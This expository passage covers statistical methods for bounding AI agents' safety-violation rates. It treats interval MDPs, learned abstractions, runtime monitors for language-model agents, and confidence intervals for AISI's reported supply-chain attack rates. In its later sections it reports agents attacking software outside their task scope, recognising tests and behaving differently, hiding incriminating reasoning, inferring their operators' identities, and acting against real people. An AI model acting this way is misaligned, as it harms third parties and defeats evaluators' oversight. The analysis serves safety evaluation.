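Suppose she knows that the probability of falling changes by at most 0.02 per metre. In a square with 10 cm sides, no two points are more than about 14 cm apart, so their fall probabilities differ by at most 0.0028. If the average over her visits is 0.005, the probability at every point in the square is between 0.0022 and 0.0078, before she allows for sampling error. One such interval for each transition between squares gives her an interval MDP, for which the usual programs can calculate the highest and lowest risk. Over 20 steps in such squares, the violation probability is between 4.3% and 14.5%.

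Smaller squares narrow the interval but require more data. The floor has 2,500 squares of this size. If speed and heading matter too and she divides each into 50 ranges, there are 6.25 million regions. Halving all the widths multiplies this number by 16.

Gaussian processes use the data more efficiently. These statistical models predict a value at every point, with an uncertainty that grows with distance from the data. In deep kernel learning, a neural network first transforms the points and so determines which ones the model treats as similar. Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian used this method in *Promises of Deep Kernel Learning for Control Synthesis* (2023) to learn an unknown system and turn the result into an interval MDP. In 2024 they published tighter limits on the prediction error for systems with bounded noise.

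Those limits assume that the unknown function isn't too complex under the model's similarity measure. This assumption plays the same role as the 0.02 per metre. If the floor has a hole 3 cm wide between two measured points, the fall probability changes far more sharply than the analyst assumed, and her interval can be wrong even if her calculations are correct. A sharp change in the measurements can refute such an assumption, but no measurements can prove that it holds at unmeasured places.

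### Measuring the loss of a latent model

A neural network can also define the regions. In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction of Markov Decision Processes* (2022), Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez train a network that assigns every real state s to one of finitely many latent states z, together with a transition table for the latent states. They then measure how well this small model fits the real system under the policy in question.

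Their guarantees are for discounted values, but a similar argument works with a time limit. Suppose the policy uses only the latent state z, and z shows whether the state is unsafe. Let L be the total variation distance between the real distribution over the next latent state and the one in the table, averaged over the steps of the agent's own episodes. The refined simulation lemma weights each error by how often the real agent meets it, so the probabilities of a violation within n steps in the real system and in the table differ by at most nL. Knowing the average error is therefore enough to check the policy and start states it was averaged over, but not to check a different policy or a shield that has to judge each state separately.

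Because L is an average, the number of transitions needed to estimate it doesn't depend on the number of states. But the analyst can't observe L directly, since each real state occurs only once and is followed by only one next state. Delgrange and colleagues instead average 1 − P̂(z′ | z, a), which is one minus the table's probability for the observed transition. Apart from sampling error, this average is at least L.

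This average equals L in a deterministic system but can be far too large in a random one. For the slippery cell with probabilities of 0.9, 0.075, 0.02 and 0.005, the average is 0.184 even for a perfect table. Over 20 steps, this gives a bound of 3.7 on the error in a probability, which is useless because that error cannot exceed 1.

The transitions used to measure L must come from real episodes of the policy. An analyst who has 738 episodes can count the violations directly, without the latent model. The model is useful for answering many questions about the same policy or finding which states its risk comes from.

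### Linear and low-rank dynamics

Another approach assumes that a few unknown quantities determine all the transition probabilities. In a linear MDP, the transition probabilities have the form

P(s′ | s, a) = φ_1(s, a) · μ_1(s′) + … + φ_d(s, a) · μ_d(s′)

The analyst knows the d features φ_i of every state and action but must learn the μ_i. Jin, Yang, Wang and Jordan showed in 2020 that an agent can learn a good policy in such a system with an amount of data that depends on d and the horizon but not on the number of states.

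The floor's wetness could serve as the feature for estimating the chance of falling. If w is the wetness at a point, from 0 to 1, the probability of falling there might be (1 − w) · 0.002 + w · 0.02. The analyst then has to learn only two numbers, the fall probabilities at w = 0 and w = 1, however many points the floor has.

The formula also lets her predict the risk where she has no data, but the errors grow when she extends the line. Suppose she has measured the fall probability to within 0.001 at w = 0 and w = 0.2. Her prediction at w = 1 can then be off by 0.009, when the true value is 0.02. If puddles form above w = 0.5 and make the floor much more slippery, the line is wrong there, and she cannot discover this by visiting drier places, however often.

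In a low-rank MDP, the same formula holds, but the algorithm has to find the features itself, usually within a given set of candidates that must include the right ones. Du, Kakade, Wang and Yang proved in 2020 that when the formula is only approximately correct, finding a good policy can take a number of episodes exponential in the horizon unless the error is below a certain threshold.

### Counting the violations of a neural policy

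The bound on the number of episodes needs none of these assumptions, because it does not involve the states. In *Deep Statistical Model Checking* (2020), Gros, Hermanns and colleagues applied it to neural networks trained to drive a vehicle around a racetrack on a grid, where the vehicle sometimes fails to respond to the controls. They used a statistical model checker to estimate the probability of a crash.

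The racetrack has few enough states for exact model checking, so the network's risk could be compared with that of the best possible policy. Sampling alone wouldn't have revealed the difference between them.

The episodes must still come from running the frozen network in a faithful simulator or the real system. If a learned world model replaces either one, the model's accuracy matters again.

### Markov chains from the runs of language-model agents

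A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions such as running commands or controlling a robot. Its state includes all the text it has read and written, and that text gets longer at every step, so no state recurs within an episode.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) reduces such a system to a small table of abstract states. A domain expert chooses yes-or-no statements such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen", and each combination of answers is an abstract state. ProbGuard estimates the transition probabilities between these states from recorded runs. In the paper's example, 31 of 184 transitions from the state with the stove off and the agent in the kitchen lead to the stove being on, which gives a probability of 16.85%. ProbGuard also adds a small constant to the count of every transition that the expert considers possible,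 so that none of them has an estimated probability of zero. While the agent runs, a monitor calculates the probability of staying safe from the current abstract state and intervenes if it is too low.

The calculation treats the abstract states as a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the present one. But Wang, Poskitt and colleagues describe the agent's policy as depending on the whole history of the interaction. If the abstract state omits history that affects what happens next, the learned chain can be badly wrong.

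For example, the paper's own safety rule for the kitchen forbids the agent to be away for more than 10 minutes while the stove is on. Suppose one agent always returns after 9 minutes and another always after 11, and the table has a single state for "away with the stove on", updated every minute. The first agent stays in this state in 8 of every 9 transitions, so under the chain it is away for more than 10 minutes with probability (8/9)^10.

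| Agent's trips | True probability of breaking the rule | Probability according to the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Always 9 minutes | 0% | 31% |
| Always 11 minutes | 100% | 39% |

If the process is not a Markov chain, more runs would not correct the learned chain's wrong figures. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues provide a PAC analysis of how much data the learned chain needs, but a bound on the error of the frequencies can't show that the process is a Markov chain.

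An automaton that counts the minutes would solve the problem in this example, and ProbGuard does combine its chain with an automaton for traffic rules. But the automaton tracks only what the safety rule refers to, and the agent may also be acting on an instruction from an hour ago that no abstract state records. An analyst can look for such effects by grouping the visits to a state by what came before and comparing the next-state frequencies across groups. If the differences are larger than chance would explain, the state isn't Markovian. Finding no such difference doesn't rule out an effect from some other part of the history.

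The monitor can be useful even if its Markov chain is incorrect. In tests with simulated household robots, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues found that prompting the agent again after a warning reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept 80% of the completed tasks. Stopping the agent instead reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but fewer tasks were completed than with prompting. These figures come from running the monitored agent and counting the outcomes, so they don't depend on the Markov assumption.

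### Violation rates of 29.2% and 6.3%

In September 2026, AISI published counts of this kind for language-model agents on simulated security tasks, where a violation was an attempt to plant malicious code in software outside the task's scope. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, report violations in 29% of runs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 6% of runs of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives 29.2% and 6.3%.

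AISI ran each of 100 scenarios five times, for about 500 runs per model, so the two rates correspond to about 146 and 31 violations. The Clopper-Pearson calculation requires independent runs, but the five runs of a scenario start from the same situation, and violations are more likely in some situations than in others. In the extreme case, all five runs of a scenario would end the same way, and the sample would give only as much information as 100 independent runs.

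| Model | Observed rate | 95% interval for 500 independent runs | 95% interval for 100 independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% | 25.2% to 33.4% | 20.4% to 38.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 4.3% to 8.8% | 2.2% to 12.6% |

The narrower intervals are appropriate for these 100 scenarios. For other scenarios written the same way, the right interval has a width between those in the two columns. The difference between the models is clear with either set of intervals.

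An older model, GPT-5.5, had no violations, but Souly and colleagues ran it on a smaller set of scenarios. Even 50 clean runs would be consistent with a true violation rate of almost 6%. The researchers regard the measured rates as lower bounds because some runs reached their limit before the agent had finished. For any bounded safety property, a longer horizon cannot lower the violation probability.

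These intervals do not estimate the rate in ordinary use, because AISI wrote the scenarios to provoke this behaviour and switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards. The rate also depends heavily on the wording of the task. Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios that had produced the most violations in early tests and added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Violations fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Treating the runs as independent, the intervals are 37.4% to 66.3% before the change and 2.3% to 19.6% after it.

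A different set of tasks can even reverse which of the two models appears safer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. AISI found a violation rate more than four times as high for Astra as for Sol. Both results can be correct, because the tasks and the violations were different. A sample as large as OpenAI's gives a very narrow interval for tasks of that kind, but no information about AISI's scenarios unless they resemble those tasks.

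### Agents that recognise a test

Even tests that copy real tasks closely can mislead if the agent notices that it is in a test. The policy is then a fixed rule, as the guarantee requires, but the rule responds to signs of testing that are absent in deployment. Let r be the share of test episodes that the agent recognises, p_R its violation probability in those and p_U its violation probability in the others. The estimate approaches

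q = r · p_R + (1 − r) · p_U

If the agent never mistakes real use for a test, and the unrecognised tests resemble real use, the violation probability in deployment is p_U, the violation probability in unrecognised tests. Suppose the agent recognises 80% of the tests and behaves perfectly in them, but breaks the rule in 5% of the rest. The violation rate across all the tests is then 1%. A million episodes would give a very narrow confidence interval around 1%, while the rate in deployment would be 5%.

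An analyst who knew r could correct for this. Since p_R can't be negative, p_U is at most q/(1 − r), which is 5% here. If r is 1, the tests contain no information about p_U. Reweighting the episodes can correct an unrepresentative mixture of start states, but it doesn't help when r is 1 because the sample contains no episode in which the agent believed it was in real use.

Measuring r is difficult. Evaluators can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. If they find such remarks in only 50% of the episodes when r is 80%, they will calculate an upper limit of 2% for p_U instead of 5%. Souly and colleagues report that their tools sometimes missed Astra's statements that its environment was simulated. OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol and includes less incriminating information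 in it. OpenAI also cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and that readers should take its findings on evaluation awareness into account.

Agents can find many clues if they look for them. In April 2026, AISI described an experiment in which it ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the research there.

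Recognising a test can also make an agent less careful, so that the test overstates the risk. Astra sometimes justified its violations by saying that the targets were simulated. If it recognised half of the runs and violated the scope in 50% of those, an overall rate of 29.2% would mean a rate of 8.4% in the other half. Souly and colleagues think that awareness of the simulation may have caused some of the violations, and perhaps part of the difference between Astra and Sol, but they can't say how much.

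The runs also don't divide neatly into recognised and unrecognised. Astra often called the same target real and simulated at different points in a single run, and it attacked some targets after describing them as probably real. It also cited false evidence of simulation, such as a 64-character code that it counted as having 63 characters. Its stated belief that the targets were simulated may therefore have been an excuse for the violations rather than their cause. The violations broke the rules of the task whether or not the targets were real.

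Episodes with real targets avoid the doubts about simulation but can do real harm. After agents in its own cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations, AISI reviewed 122 runs and found out-of-scope actions in 10. If the runs were independent and of the same kind, the 95% interval for the share of runs with such actions would be 4.0% to 14.6%. But the runs involved several models, and most of the 19 separate actions AISI identified came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent, Anthropic's Mythos 5. The effective sample is therefore much smaller than 122.
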